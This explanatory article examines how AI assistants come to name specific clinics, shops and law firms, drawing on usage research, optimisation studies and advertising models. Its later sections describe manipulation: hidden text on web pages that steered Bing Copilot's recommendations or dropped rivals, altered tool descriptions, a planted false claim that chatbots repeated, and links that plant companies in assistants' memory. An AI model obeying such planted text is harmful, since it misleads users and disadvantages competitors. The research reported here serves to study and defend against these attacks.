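# When an AI answer becomes a referral to a specific business or provider

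## What makes an answer a referral

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in ordinary language. In their first years, they mostly gave general explanations. Someone who asked about a painful joint or a dispute with a landlord was often also advised to see a professional. Many assistants now name the clinic or law firm, and some systems can make the appointment. The change was gradual. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) dates ChatGPT's first links to online shops to August 2024. OpenAI added web search for paying subscribers that October and opened it to people without an account in February 2025 (Shi, Gu and Zhu, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, 2026). A year later, about half of US adults used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to look for information, according to *Americans and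 AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

An answer that names a business sends customers to it and away from its competitors. The business therefore has a reason to want to be named, and perhaps to pay for it, while the person who asked usually can't tell how the name got there.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that developers train to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and then train further to give answers that people rate as good. The model picks up the names of businesses from its training. It will readily name a hospital that thousands of web pages mention. It will not name a clinic that opened after the training ended, but it may still name one that has since closed.

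The operator, the company that deploys the assistant, adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model that the user normally does not see. The operator can use it to set the tone, put subjects off limits or tell the model which partners to favour. Many assistants also use retrieval when a question needs current facts. The system searches the web or a database and passes the results to the model, which writes its answer from them. Some systems also have tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a map, a product catalogue or a clinic's booking form. A system that uses tools to act for the user, by booking or buying, is an agent.

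A clinic's name in an answer may come from the training text, a page the search happened to return, a map service's ranking or the operator's instructions. Qiu and Mei (2026) similarly argue in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that commercial influence can enter through the sources a system surfaces, the options it compares and the tools it selects, as well as through the wording. Links to sources, when an answer includes them, show part of how the name got there, but without them the answer looks much the same wherever the name came from.

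### From explanation to booking

A person whose knee has hurt for four months might ask an assistant what to do. The reply can stop at several points, each leaving the person less to decide than the one before.

| What the answer contains | What the person still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Common causes of lasting knee pain, such as osteoarthritis or a torn meniscus | Whether to seek care at all |
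| The kind of professional to see: a family doctor, a physiotherapist, an orthopaedic specialist | Where to find one |
| Criteria for choosing: a licence, experience with knees, waiting time, price | Which providers meet them |
| A link to the official register of licensed practitioners | Whom to pick from the register |
| Five clinics nearby | Which of the five |
| One clinic | Whether to accept it |
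| A link to that clinic's booking page | Whether and when to book |
| A completed booking, made by an agent | Whether to cancel |

An answer that points to the register gives information, while one that lists the five clinics is a referral. The register also has a name, but it lists everyone who holds a licence, under a rule that anyone can read, and the body that runs it does not treat knees. If forty clinics in the city treat knees, the list of five leaves out thirty-five, and the person does not know why.

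An answer can favour some providers without naming any. Advice to see a surgeon before trying a physiotherapist steers the person towards a more expensive kind of provider, and a criterion such as "has its own MRI scanner" may fit exactly one clinic in town. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers: mentioning a product, framing a whole category, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping preferences over time. They argue that influence becomes harder to detect and contest as it moves away from a plain mention. A definition based on names will therefore miss some influence that matters, but anyone can check whether an answer contains a name. An auditor trying to show that the framing leans one way would need to know what the system would have written without the commercial interest.

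### The definition

A referral is an answer that names a particular business or provider in a way that invites the user to act on it. "Provider" covers professionals, clinics, shops and services of any kind. The name must be specific enough to identify one of them, so "a sports-medicine clinic" is too general, but "the physiotherapy practice on Mill Road" is enough if Mill Road has only one. The invitation need not be an instruction. If a user asks "where should I go?", the reply "Riverside Knee Clinic has appointments this week" (an invented clinic) is a referral. Naming the same clinic in a short history of knee surgery is only a mention, because it doesn't invite the user to go there.

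People are more likely to look up a brand after an assistant recommends it than after a passing mention. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, followed members of a consumer panel who had agreed to share their browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For people with no recent sign of interest in a brand, they compared the week after an assistant brought it up with matching periods two, three and four weeks before. After a recommendation, the share who searched Google for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points and the share who visited its website rose by 2.4 points. After a passing mention, the rises were 1.8 and 1.1 points. Searches and visits for rival brands that the same answers left out barely changed. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells measurements of how brands fare in AI answers, and they do not disclose the size of the panel. The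 recommendations were not randomly assigned, so some of these people may already have been leaning towards the brand when they asked.

A typical referral has two further features, which come in degrees. The user did not see who was considered, what counted for or against them, or whether anyone had an interest in the result. The user is also likely to rely on the name. The best evidence on reliance is Iannelli and Ai's *Straight to the Product* (2026), which linked conversations to browsing at twenty large online retailers from July to October 2026. Among shoppers who had not visited the store in the past week, 2.07 of every 100 answers naming a specific product led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. On 44% of the days when these shoppers opened any product page at the store, they viewed something from their own answer. The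 figure fell to 1.5% when Iannelli and Ai substituted another person's answer to a similar request.

About 98% of answers led to no such visit within the day, so reliance is far from automatic. Even on days when shoppers opened a product page at the store, more than half the time they viewed nothing the answer had named, though the gap between 44% and 1.5% suggests that the answer guided many of the rest. Neither study recorded purchases or looked at clinics or lawyers. A shopper choosing a watch can at least compare the specifications on the page, but the person with the bad knee has much less information to judge by.

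### Search results, advertisements, endorsements and doctors' letters

A page of search results puts rivals side by side and leaves the choice among them to the reader, although it also reflects a selection the reader did not see, since search companies do not publish their ranking formulas in full. Users of an AI assistant tend to stay with its answer. In records of US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is loose because sessions and queries are different units, and many ChatGPT sessions have nothing to do with finding a website.

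People still search after a referral, but they do it to reach the product the answer named. When shoppers in *Straight to the Product* ran a search shortly before reaching the store, they typed that product's name 28% of the time, compared with 1% in earlier weeks. But once at the store, they looked around a little more than usual, viewing two or more products in 31.4% of visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits.

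Something is an advertisement if somebody pays for it. A referral needs no payment, and many referrals are organic mentions, where the operator receives no money for the name appearing. Qiu and Mei found that, as of May 2026, the major documented systems kept paid content in labelled sponsored units, separate from the answer. A clinic named in the text of the knee answer is therefore a referral, while one in a sponsored unit below it is an advertisement. If payment ever determines which clinic the text names, that mention is both a referral and an advertisement.

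Endorsing a provider means praising it, which is different from sending someone there. "Riverside has excellent surgeons" only praises the clinic, while "the nearest clinic open on Saturday is Riverside" sends a person there without praising it.

Comparing an AI answer to a professional's referral is the comparison most likely to mislead, because the word "referral" suggests it. A doctor who refers a patient with a bad knee has normally examined it, passes on notes, and answers to a licensing body for the decision. Many countries also restrict what the doctor may accept in return. An AI assistant has only a few typed sentences about the knee and, by default, none of those duties. People who understand "referral" in the medical sense may assume the answer is based on checks that nobody made.

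### Hard cases

A person who writes about suicide receives the number of a public crisis line. The answer is a referral because it names a service and urges the person to call, and hardly anybody would want to prevent it. It leaves little room for steering, which means shifting the user towards a provider for someone else's benefit, because the call is usually free and the choice of number follows public guidance. The referral can still go wrong if the number is out of date or belongs to another country.

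An answer that presents the only hospital in town as the sole option for a knee problem is also a referral, because it excludes options beyond the town's own facilities. A specialist clinic half an hour away or a video consultation may suit the patient better.

The case is different when the user names the business first. Someone who asks for Riverside's opening hours has already chosen it, and an answer that gives the hours adds no invitation. If the user asks whether Riverside is any good and the assistant replies "yes, book soon", that is a referral, though probably a weaker one. The nearest evidence concerns existing customers. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, they were already visiting the brand's website at a raised rate before the assistant mentioned it, and that rate rose by only about 0.4 points in the days after. When the assistant volunteered a brand to people who had no recent contact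 with it, website visits rose by 2.2 points.

Putting the five clinics in random order removes any advantage of coming first. That advantage may be small. Iannelli and Ai found that searches for a brand rose by 2.1 points when it came first in an answer, 2.0 when it came second and 2.5 when it came third or later, so being included mattered more than position. The shuffled answer is still a referral because it names only five of the forty clinics. If it listed all forty, it would be a small register.

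A warning against a business names it and tells the user to act, but the action is to stay away, so the warning is not a referral to that business. The case is harder when a town has only two knee clinics, because "Avoid Riverside" then sends the user to the other one just as naming it would. The better reading of the definition counts this as a referral, since the user can easily supply the missing name, although a strictly literal reading would not.

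### How many people ask

The surveys agree fairly well on health questions. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found in June 2026 that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in March that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and West Health (2026), working with the polling firm Gallup, found one in four in late 2025. The person with the knee problem is therefore an ordinary user, at least for the first rows of the table. Pew's list of eight reasons did not include choosing which doctor to see, and good figures on that are lacking.

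LawRank's *Impact of AI on Legal Industry Marketing* cites a 2026 survey of 1,110 consumers in which 41.9% said they would turn to ChatGPT while researching an attorney, up from 28.1% a year earlier. The 41.9% figure is soft, because LawRank markets law firms and the survey recorded what people said they would do. Of those who would use AI to research an attorney, just over 70% would also check the result on Google.

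Shopping has the most data and the widest spread of figures. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, cite an industry estimate that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. Kaiser and Schulze cite a 2025 analysis in which only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involved something to buy. Their own study covers 973 e-commerce sites with about $20 billion in yearly revenue, from August 2024 to July 2025. One year after the links appeared, ChatGPT sent these sites less than 0.2% of their traffic. Visitors from ChatGPT bought more often than those from paid social media posts but less often than those from every other channel, though the gap with ordinary search was modest. ChatGPT's share of visits was 4.6 times as high for sites selling complicated things, including finance, law and business services, as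 for sites selling simple ones.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. A large share of people can do something occasionally while it remains a small share of conversations. The traffic figure also counts only clicks on a link, which is what web analysts mean by "referral", and Iannelli and Ai found that 89% of store visits that followed an assistant's recommendation carried no trace of its link. Even multiplying the figure by nine to correct for this would leave ChatGPT below 2% of traffic at the sites that Kaiser and Schulze studied. But their data end in mid-2025, and use has grown since. Shi and colleagues report that in November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at one-fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search.

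### Should an assistant name anyone?

The argument for naming providers assumes that people who get the right general advice, such as "see a specialist", but no name will often get no further. A good deal of circumstantial evidence supports this. In England and Wales, around 32% of adults with a legal problem receive no professional help, and the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* lists not knowing where to turn among the common reasons, along with cost and complexity. In the United States, 18% of those who used AI for health information told KFF that lacking a regular provider was a major reason they did so. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports, also from KFF polling, that about 42% of people who took physical health advice from AI never followed it up with a professional.

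Searching takes effort too, and many people do little of it. Legal Futures' *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services* reports that a record 44% of UK legal clients shopped around, which means that most did not. *Consumer understanding and use of Digital Comparison Tools*, research for the Solicitors Regulation Authority, found that just over a quarter of respondents had looked at a single provider in detail before choosing. A list of five plausible clinics with prices and waiting times would be an improvement on that. None of this proves that a name would have prompted the people who did nothing to act. Some of the 42% presumably did not need a doctor, and a name does not help a person who cannot pay. Of KFF's respondents, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI.

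The argument for caution is that a helpful reply about one's own knee sounds like advice from someone with no stake in the matter. If people take it that way, whoever controls the selection can use that trust without their noticing. Salvi and colleagues tested this with a catalogue of e-books, a fifth of which they had marked at random as sponsored. When they instructed a model to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants picked one, and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. Because the models were told to persuade, the result shows what such a system could do rather than what operators now run. Choosing the wrong clinic for knee surgery would also be more serious than choosing the wrong e-book.

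Caution is needed even when no one pays for the referral. A family doctor who judges physiotherapists poorly misdirects only their own patients, but an assistant that half a city consults may send most of the city's knee patients to the same clinic just because its website is well written.

A person may need a name and also be unable to judge whether it is a good one. Much then depends on whether they can see how the name was chosen. An answer that listed five clinics, stated the rule used to select them and linked to the full register would keep most of the convenience of being given a name. But the operator would have to be able to state the rule, and there may not be one if the names came from training text and whatever pages a search returned.

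## How a business gets named without paying the AI company

If an assistant names five of the forty knee clinics in a town and none of the five has paid the operator, all five are organic mentions. The model's training, the system's searches, the search engine's ranking and the model's summary each removed some of the other clinics. People with something to sell wrote many of the pages the answer draws on.

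### From question to shortlist

A model can name businesses it learned about in training without searching the web. To name others it has to search, and whether it does depends heavily on the question. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 questions that people had put to ChatGPT. Although the sample was small, 18 of the 23 commercial questions triggered at least one web search, compared with 2 of the 55 informational ones. A model will probably rely on its training to explain why a knee hurts, but search the web, where businesses compete for attention, when asked "which clinic should I go to?"

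*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of such systems, in which a model first rewrites the question as several simpler queries and a search engine then returns ranked pages for each. The rewriting can change what the person asked. In Tannenbaum's sample, both of the informational questions that triggered a search became commercial queries. A hypothetical example would be a question about how knee braces work becoming a search for the best one to buy.

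The model receives only a few of the pages that the search returns, and sometimes only short extracts from them. Aggarwal and colleagues' test system used Google's top five results. A clinic whose website ranked twentieth would be left out at this stage, unless another retrieved page mentioned it or the model could name it from its training data. The model then condenses the retrieved text into a handful of names.

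Tannenbaum offers a rough formula for the whole process:

visibility ≈ match × exposure × selection + prior

Match means that a page answers the question, exposure means that the system finds the page, and selection means that the model names the brand in its answer. The prior is the chance that the model names the brand without any visible source. Because the first three terms are multiplied, their product is low if any one of them is low. If a clinic has a suitable page that turns up in half of all searches, and the model names the clinic in half of those cases, these three steps produce a mention in a quarter of answers. The formula is a memory aid and does not describe any company's software.

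GPT and Gemini mentioned a brand much more often when its website was among their sources, according to Tannenbaum's analysis of 34,960 answers to questions that did not name a brand. With the website among the sources, GPT mentioned the brand in 49.0% of answers and Gemini in 58.4%, compared with 2.8% and 3.8% when the website was absent and the system had not searched for the brand by name. Famous brands might be both cited and mentioned more often, so Tannenbaum also compared repeated runs of the same question on the same system. Runs that cited the brand's website still mentioned the brand more often, by 40 percentage points on GPT and 49 on Gemini.

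That comparison removes most of the effect of fame, but it doesn't show whether citing a clinic's website leads a system to name the clinic. The system may instead cite the website because it is about to name the clinic. Tannenbaum works for Aiso Boost, which measures brands' visibility in AI answers, and the data come from the company's projects.

A model's prior tendency to name a brand also matters. In a separate test, Tannenbaum asked ChatGPT 16 questions ten times each. Four never produced a citation, yet established brands could still appear in the answers. In the larger data set, a brand's record in earlier runs predicted the next answer somewhat better than the sources retrieved for that answer did, and a newly opened clinic has no such record.

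### The pages the model reads

A question about which provider is best leads to pages that compare providers, and many of those exist to earn money.

| Kind of page | How money can shape it |
|---|---|
| "Best of" list on a magazine or blog | The publisher may earn an affiliate commission, a payment when a reader buys, and leave out products that pay none |
| A company's own ranking of its market | The company chooses the rivals and puts itself first |
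| Directory of professionals | Businesses may pay for a featured place or a fuller profile |
| Customer reviews | A business can solicit reviews from happy customers, or buy fake ones |
| Map listing | The business fills in much of its own profile, and its reviews can affect its rank |
| Press release | The company writes the text and pays a service to distribute it |

A person who opens a directory may see a clinic labelled "featured", but a model that summarises the directory can name the clinic without mentioning the label.

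Companies' rankings of themselves appear to make it into AI answers often. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain recalled a study of questions asking for the best of something, in which ChatGPT cited a blog post by a company ranking itself first in around 44% of cases. The figure is second-hand, so the exact number deserves little weight. There are also examples in fields where a bad choice can do more harm. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that answers about hair-transplant clinics and about companies selling gold for retirement accounts drew on promotional press releases.

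Different assistants also rely on different pages. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the websites they displayed as sources, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. Contracts may be part of the reason. OpenAI and Google both have agreements for live access to the forum site Reddit, and OpenAI has another with Axel Springer, which publishes Politico and Business Insider. A clinic that people praise on a licensed forum may therefore have an advantage that neither the clinic nor the forum's users planned.

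### Writing pages for the model

Businesses have responded with generative engine optimisation, which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems cite or name them more often. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. They collected 10,000 questions, fetched the top five Google results for each and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from those pages. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, had a model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

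"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" measured a page's visibility mainly as the share of the answer's words that cited it, giving more weight to sentences near the top. An unaltered page scored 19.3%, close to an equal share among five sources. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and adding citations to 24.6%. The well-known "gains of up to 40%" are relative, and the largest is about eight percentage points. Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered the score to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, adding quotations raised the same measure by about a fifth.

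These results are weaker evidence about referrals than marketers tend to assume. Four-fifths of the questions were requests for information, and a page can supply a third of an answer that recommends nobody. The scores also add up to 100% across the sources, so one page can gain only what others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the top page lost 30%. They saw this as good news for small businesses, which rarely reach the top of Google, and it might be if those businesses are the ones that rewrite their pages.

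*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test on current systems. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product page on a public website, one plain original and five produced by different optimisation methods. All six versions listed the same specifications. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the six pages and rank the products. If the wording made no difference, each version would rank first about 17% of the time.

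A method called CORE, which repeatedly revises a text according to how a model ranks it, worked best for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. The original text had the worst average rank on all three. Adding statistics, one of the strongest methods in 2023, worked best for no more than 11.3% of brands on any of them. An automated check also found unsupported numbers in all 80 descriptions written this way, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention" that appeared nowhere in the product's specifications.

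So wording can still decide which of several identical products comes first. The gain is much less dependable for a particular brand, because any two of the three systems chose the same winner for only about half to two-thirds of brands. Link order also mattered. With equal prices and shuffled links, CORE won 82.5% of the time on Gemini, but it won less than 30% of the time when Kong and colleagues always listed it last, or always first. By contrast, Claude, which received the text directly rather than having to open web pages, gave CORE the worst average rank and chose the plain original most often.

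Two features of the design probably make the winner look better than it is. CORE's final versions had been tuned partly on ChatGPT's own rankings of these products, and the systems received the pages' addresses, so they didn't have to find them. In an ordinary search, a clinic's rewritten page would first have to compete with the rest of the web to be found. Kong and colleagues cite a simulation, SAGEO Arena, in which gains at the writing stage could disappear during retrieval.

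### Planting a name

Optimisation becomes manipulation when the text is written to mislead the model. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put up 50 web pages for invented products and added text to some of them to sway an AI system. They then asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search assistant, to recommend a camera. Copilot always recommended both of two comparable cameras until the text was added to one camera's page. It then recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since that camera had already been recommended every time, the whole effect came from Copilot recommending the other one less often.

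In most of these tests, the researchers told the assistant to search their own website, so the pages did not have to rank in search results. They report that the manipulation also worked with more general requests. The effects were larger, up to 7.2 times, when they altered the descriptions of tools that a model chooses from. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in 2024 and began adding protections, so the exact figures apply to older systems.

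The paper's findings about competition may hold up longer than its numbers. Each seller gained by manipulating its page, whatever the others did, but when several did so, they all appeared in fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several manipulated pages.

Germain used a simpler method for a BBC story. He published an article on his own little-read website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. Gizmodo points out that his page had no competition because almost nobody searches for this subject. Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos then tried to take the title with her own article and failed. Germain says this was because the BBC story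 and several blog posts had already repeated his version.

The two attempts suggest that a name is easy to plant in an AI answer when little has been published on the subject, and harder when other pages already agree with each other. Knee clinics in a medium-sized town fall somewhere in between. Far less has been published about the town's forty clinics than about phones, and for a narrow request, such as a clinic that treats dancers' knees, there might be only one relevant page. A fraudulent shop can also take advantage of this lack of information.

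Some companies try to plant themselves in an assistant's memory through its user. Many assistants have this kind of memory, which carries facts and preferences over from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts to add a company to it, typically as a trusted source. The attempts came from 31 real businesses in fields that included health, finance and legal services, and one of the businesses sold security software. Most of the links were hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI.

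Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an answer. It could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours, and it sells protection against such attacks, which gives it some reason to stress the danger. But a planted memory, unlike a planted web page, alters only one person's answers, so a researcher who asks the same question from a fresh account will see nothing wrong. The person affected can usually find and delete the entry in the assistant's settings, if they think to look.

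### Asking the same question twice

Even without any interference, the list of names changes between attempts. Language models choose each word partly at random, and the pages a search returns can also change. The audience-research company SparkToro tested this with Gumshoe, which sells tracking of AI answers. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers ran 12 fixed questions through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. Two answers contained the same list less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order about 0.1% of the time.

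Requiring two lists to match exactly is a strict test, because one different name out of ten counts as a failure. A more lenient measure divides the number of names that two answers share by the number of different names across both. Two lists of five clinics with three in common contain seven different clinics, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

Three 2026 studies used this measure on repeated questions. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, by Jack, Lehman and colleagues, found overlaps between 0.50 and 0.61 in about 6,000 reruns on OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Don't Measure Once* compared answers from four AI search systems within a day of each other and found somewhat less agreement, while *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* found considerably more. Jack and colleagues also reworded the questions, which lowered the overlap further.

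| What changed between the two questions | Overlap of names | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 to 0.84 | *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* |
| Nothing | 0.50 to 0.61 | Jack and colleagues |
| Nothing; asked within a day, about electronics and telecoms | 0.46 to 0.48 | *Don't Measure Once* |
| Wording only ("best" for "top") | 0.29 | Jack and colleagues |
| An added requirement | 0.14 | Jack and colleagues |

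The last row isn't worrying, because a person who adds a requirement wants a different answer. The row above it is more troubling. People who ask for the "top" knee clinic and people who ask for the "best" one want the same thing, but on these figures they could expect fewer than a third of the names to match. Jack and colleagues studied products such as business software, so the figures may not apply to clinics. They also work for Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how AI systems present brands.

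In SparkToro's study, Gumshoe ran 142 differently worded requests for headphones, all with the same purpose, 994 times in total. The leading brands appeared about as often as they would have if one request had been repeated. This can be true alongside the seemingly opposite finding of Jack and colleagues, because SparkToro counted how often each brand came up over hundreds of answers, while Jack and colleagues compared answers in pairs. A few leaders can appear in most answers while the rest of the list keeps changing. The average over hundreds of answers is useful to a company that tracks its brand, but a patient normally asks once and acts on the answer.

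SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked where to go for cancer care, named City of Hope, a hospital in California, in 69 of 71 answers but put it first in only about a third of them. The order is therefore very weak evidence of which hospital is better. Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, objects that these lists come with no criteria, such as patients' survival, comfort of care or the ratio of doctors to nurses. Readers of a published hospital ranking can at least find out its criteria, though these may be poor.

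Which businesses get named also depends on the assistant. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude disagreed about which brands to recommend roughly two-thirds of the time across 215 commercial questions.

Users can't tell any of this from the tone of an answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers in which it recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of those answers. But when the researchers asked the same question three times, between 27% and 40% of questions, depending on the system, got some answers that named a best product and some that didn't.

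Their audit also casts some doubt on figures from other studies. Researchers often send questions through the interface companies provide for software developers, which is easier to automate than the app. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions both ways within a fraction of a second, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their source websites, and the two versions of Gemini 14.8%. A study that uses the developer interface may therefore report recommendations that ordinary users never see.

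### The advantage of being known

Despite this variation, the businesses that AI answers name consistently tend to be famous. When Nestaas and colleagues had Bing Copilot choose between cameras they had invented and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended the real cameras nearly twice as often if the pages were unaltered. Manipulating the invented camera's page closed the gap. In SparkToro's test, answers about cloud computing for startups almost always named Amazon and Google.

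A preference for known names is partly sensible. A camera maker that has been in business for decades has given buyers more evidence than an unknown one, and a hospital may be famous because its surgeons are good. None of these tests separates reputation from quality. The harm is easier to see when fame in one country determines an answer in another. The Australian consumer organisation CHOICE found in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that chatbots named models that are not widely available in Australia unless the question was specific enough.

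SparkToro found the most stable answers in small markets, where the same few names kept returning. Greater Los Angeles has eleven dealerships that sell Volvos, but the assistants named only nine of them across all the runs. The other two appear on Google Maps, and SparkToro could not say why no assistant mentioned them. One answer could easily list eleven dealerships, but in a market with forty knee clinics, many more could go unnamed. Those clinics would also miss the patients whose reviews might have led assistants to name them.

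### Whether unpaid means neutral

An organic mention, one the AI company wasn't paid for, can still result from a payment to someone else. Suppose Riverside Knee Clinic pays a local directory for a featured place. The directory lists Riverside first, the page ranks well in search, and an assistant reads it and names Riverside. This case could be consistent with OpenAI's statement that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and with Anthropic's similar promise about Claude.

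Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference an intervention makes to the probability that a model recommends something, compared with what the model would otherwise have produced. For Riverside, one could test this by removing the featured listing and asking the same question many times. No such test exists for the web as a whole, because removing every page written to win customers would probably leave too little about local knee clinics to answer the question. An organic mention can be free of a particular payment, but it still draws on a web that isn't commercially neutral.

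Qiu and Mei also distinguish three cases and match each with a response: disclosure for payments to the platform, antitrust enforcement for a platform's favouring of its own products, and platform security for steering by outsiders without the platform's cooperation. Riverside's listing doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases. The operator cannot disclose a payment it doesn't know about, and a security team has no attack to stop, because the clinic bought an ordinary advertisement on someone else's website.

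Search engines have always had this problem. Companies have spent decades trying to climb their rankings, and affiliate lists and paid directories flourished there long before chatbots. People never treated ten links as ten equal options either, since clicks fall off steeply after the first few results. The comparison holds for retrieval, because an assistant that searches the web often inherits the search engine's ranking, including any effect money had on it.

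A person who clicks on "The ten best knee clinics" and lands on Riverside's own website can see who wrote the list and discount it. When an assistant summarizes the list, Riverside's opinion of itself reads like the rest of the answer. The answer may include a link, but as Scientific American's interviewer remarks, the cited page sometimes doesn't show where the claim came from. AI answers can also be used against competitors. Nestaas and colleagues found that text on one company's page could make an AI system drop another company from its answer, whereas they knew of no clear way to push a rival down in ordinary search results.

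A summary could also be an improvement. A model can read many pages in seconds and flag that the top-ranked clinic published the ranking, which few patients would take the time to check. Claude's preference for the plain product pages in the test by Kong and colleagues shows that models don't always favour the most heavily optimised text. An operator could train its model to discount self-rankings and to report when a source takes money from the businesses it lists. The operator would have to find out which sources do, and directories have little reason to disclose this.

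Outsiders will also find mistakes harder to detect in an assistant's answers than in search results. A clinic that drops from third to ninth place in a search engine can check its rank and complain. To learn how often an assistant leaves it out, the clinic would have to ask many times, in many wordings and on every major app. Even then, it could not see what other companies have planted in the memories that assistants save about its patients.

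## Who pays when a business is named

A directory earns money when Riverside Knee Clinic buys a featured place in it. AI companies can also earn money from the businesses people ask about, in several ways. How an AI company earns this money determines what it would gain from sending a patient to one clinic rather than another.

### Ways an operator can earn

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about knee pain and see a sponsored listing for Riverside below the answer. Ten click, two leave a phone number and one pays $600 for treatment. If Riverside pays $60 per thousand views, the operator earns $60 whatever those people do next. At $4 per click, the operator earns $40. At $25 per lead (a person who leaves contact details), it earns $50. An affiliate commission of 8% on the treatment would earn it $48.

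The example is hypothetical, but two of its prices are realistic. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, puts the price of ads in OpenAI's first pilot at roughly $60 per thousand views. OpenAI now recommends in *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

The four sums are similar, but the incentives differ. If a rival replaced Riverside and its ad attracted twenty clicks, the operator would earn twice as much under per-click pricing but no more under per-view pricing. If the rival also charged $1,200 for the treatment, one sale would bring in double the commission. An advertiser that pays per view loses money if nobody is interested, and one that pays per click loses money if the clicks lead to nothing. Charging only for a completed action moves the risk of unproductive clicks to the platform, as the marketing site thekeyword.co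 points out.

| Arrangement | The operator earns when | What it gains if users choose one provider over another |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per view | A sponsored unit appears | Nothing, unless the providers pay different prices per view |
| Payment per click | A user clicks the unit | More from providers that bid high and attract clicks |
| Payment per lead | A user leaves contact details | More from providers that pay well for enquiries, even if few enquirers become customers |
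| Affiliate commission | A referred user buys or signs up | More from expensive providers and high commission rates, nothing from providers outside the scheme |
| Checkout fee | A user completes a purchase inside the assistant | A fee from sellers that use the checkout, nothing from the rest |
| Sponsored follow-up question | A user sees or selects a suggested question that a business bought | Income from the business whose subject the conversation turns to |
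| Favouring its own services | A user moves to another of the operator's products | The profit on the sale, or more use of the product |
| Subscription without advertising | A user renews | Nothing directly, though a bad referral may lose a subscriber |

Commissions and checkout fees tie an operator's revenue to the answer more closely than advertisements do. An operator that sells labelled ads can earn from Riverside without naming it in the answer, but one that relies on commissions earns nothing when the answer sends someone to a business outside its scheme.

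An operator that sells ads below the answer still has some financial interest in what the answer says. A patient who reads that Riverside has appointments this week may go straight there and never look at the ad. An operator that charges per click could therefore earn more from an answer that lists criteria and leaves the choice to the patient. An operator may not act on this incentive, especially if it worries about losing users.

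A sponsored follow-up question differs from an ordinary ad in that the advertiser pays for the question and the assistant writes the answer. Riverside might pay for the suggestion "How do clinics treat a torn meniscus without surgery?", which the assistant would answer if the user selected it. If few local clinics offer that treatment, the question may be enough to bring up the clinic's name.

Subscription income removes the direct reward for naming a particular provider, but it doesn't give the operator a strong reason to find the best one. Patients often can't tell whether a clinic was a good choice, so a subscriber who likes the answer will probably renew either way.

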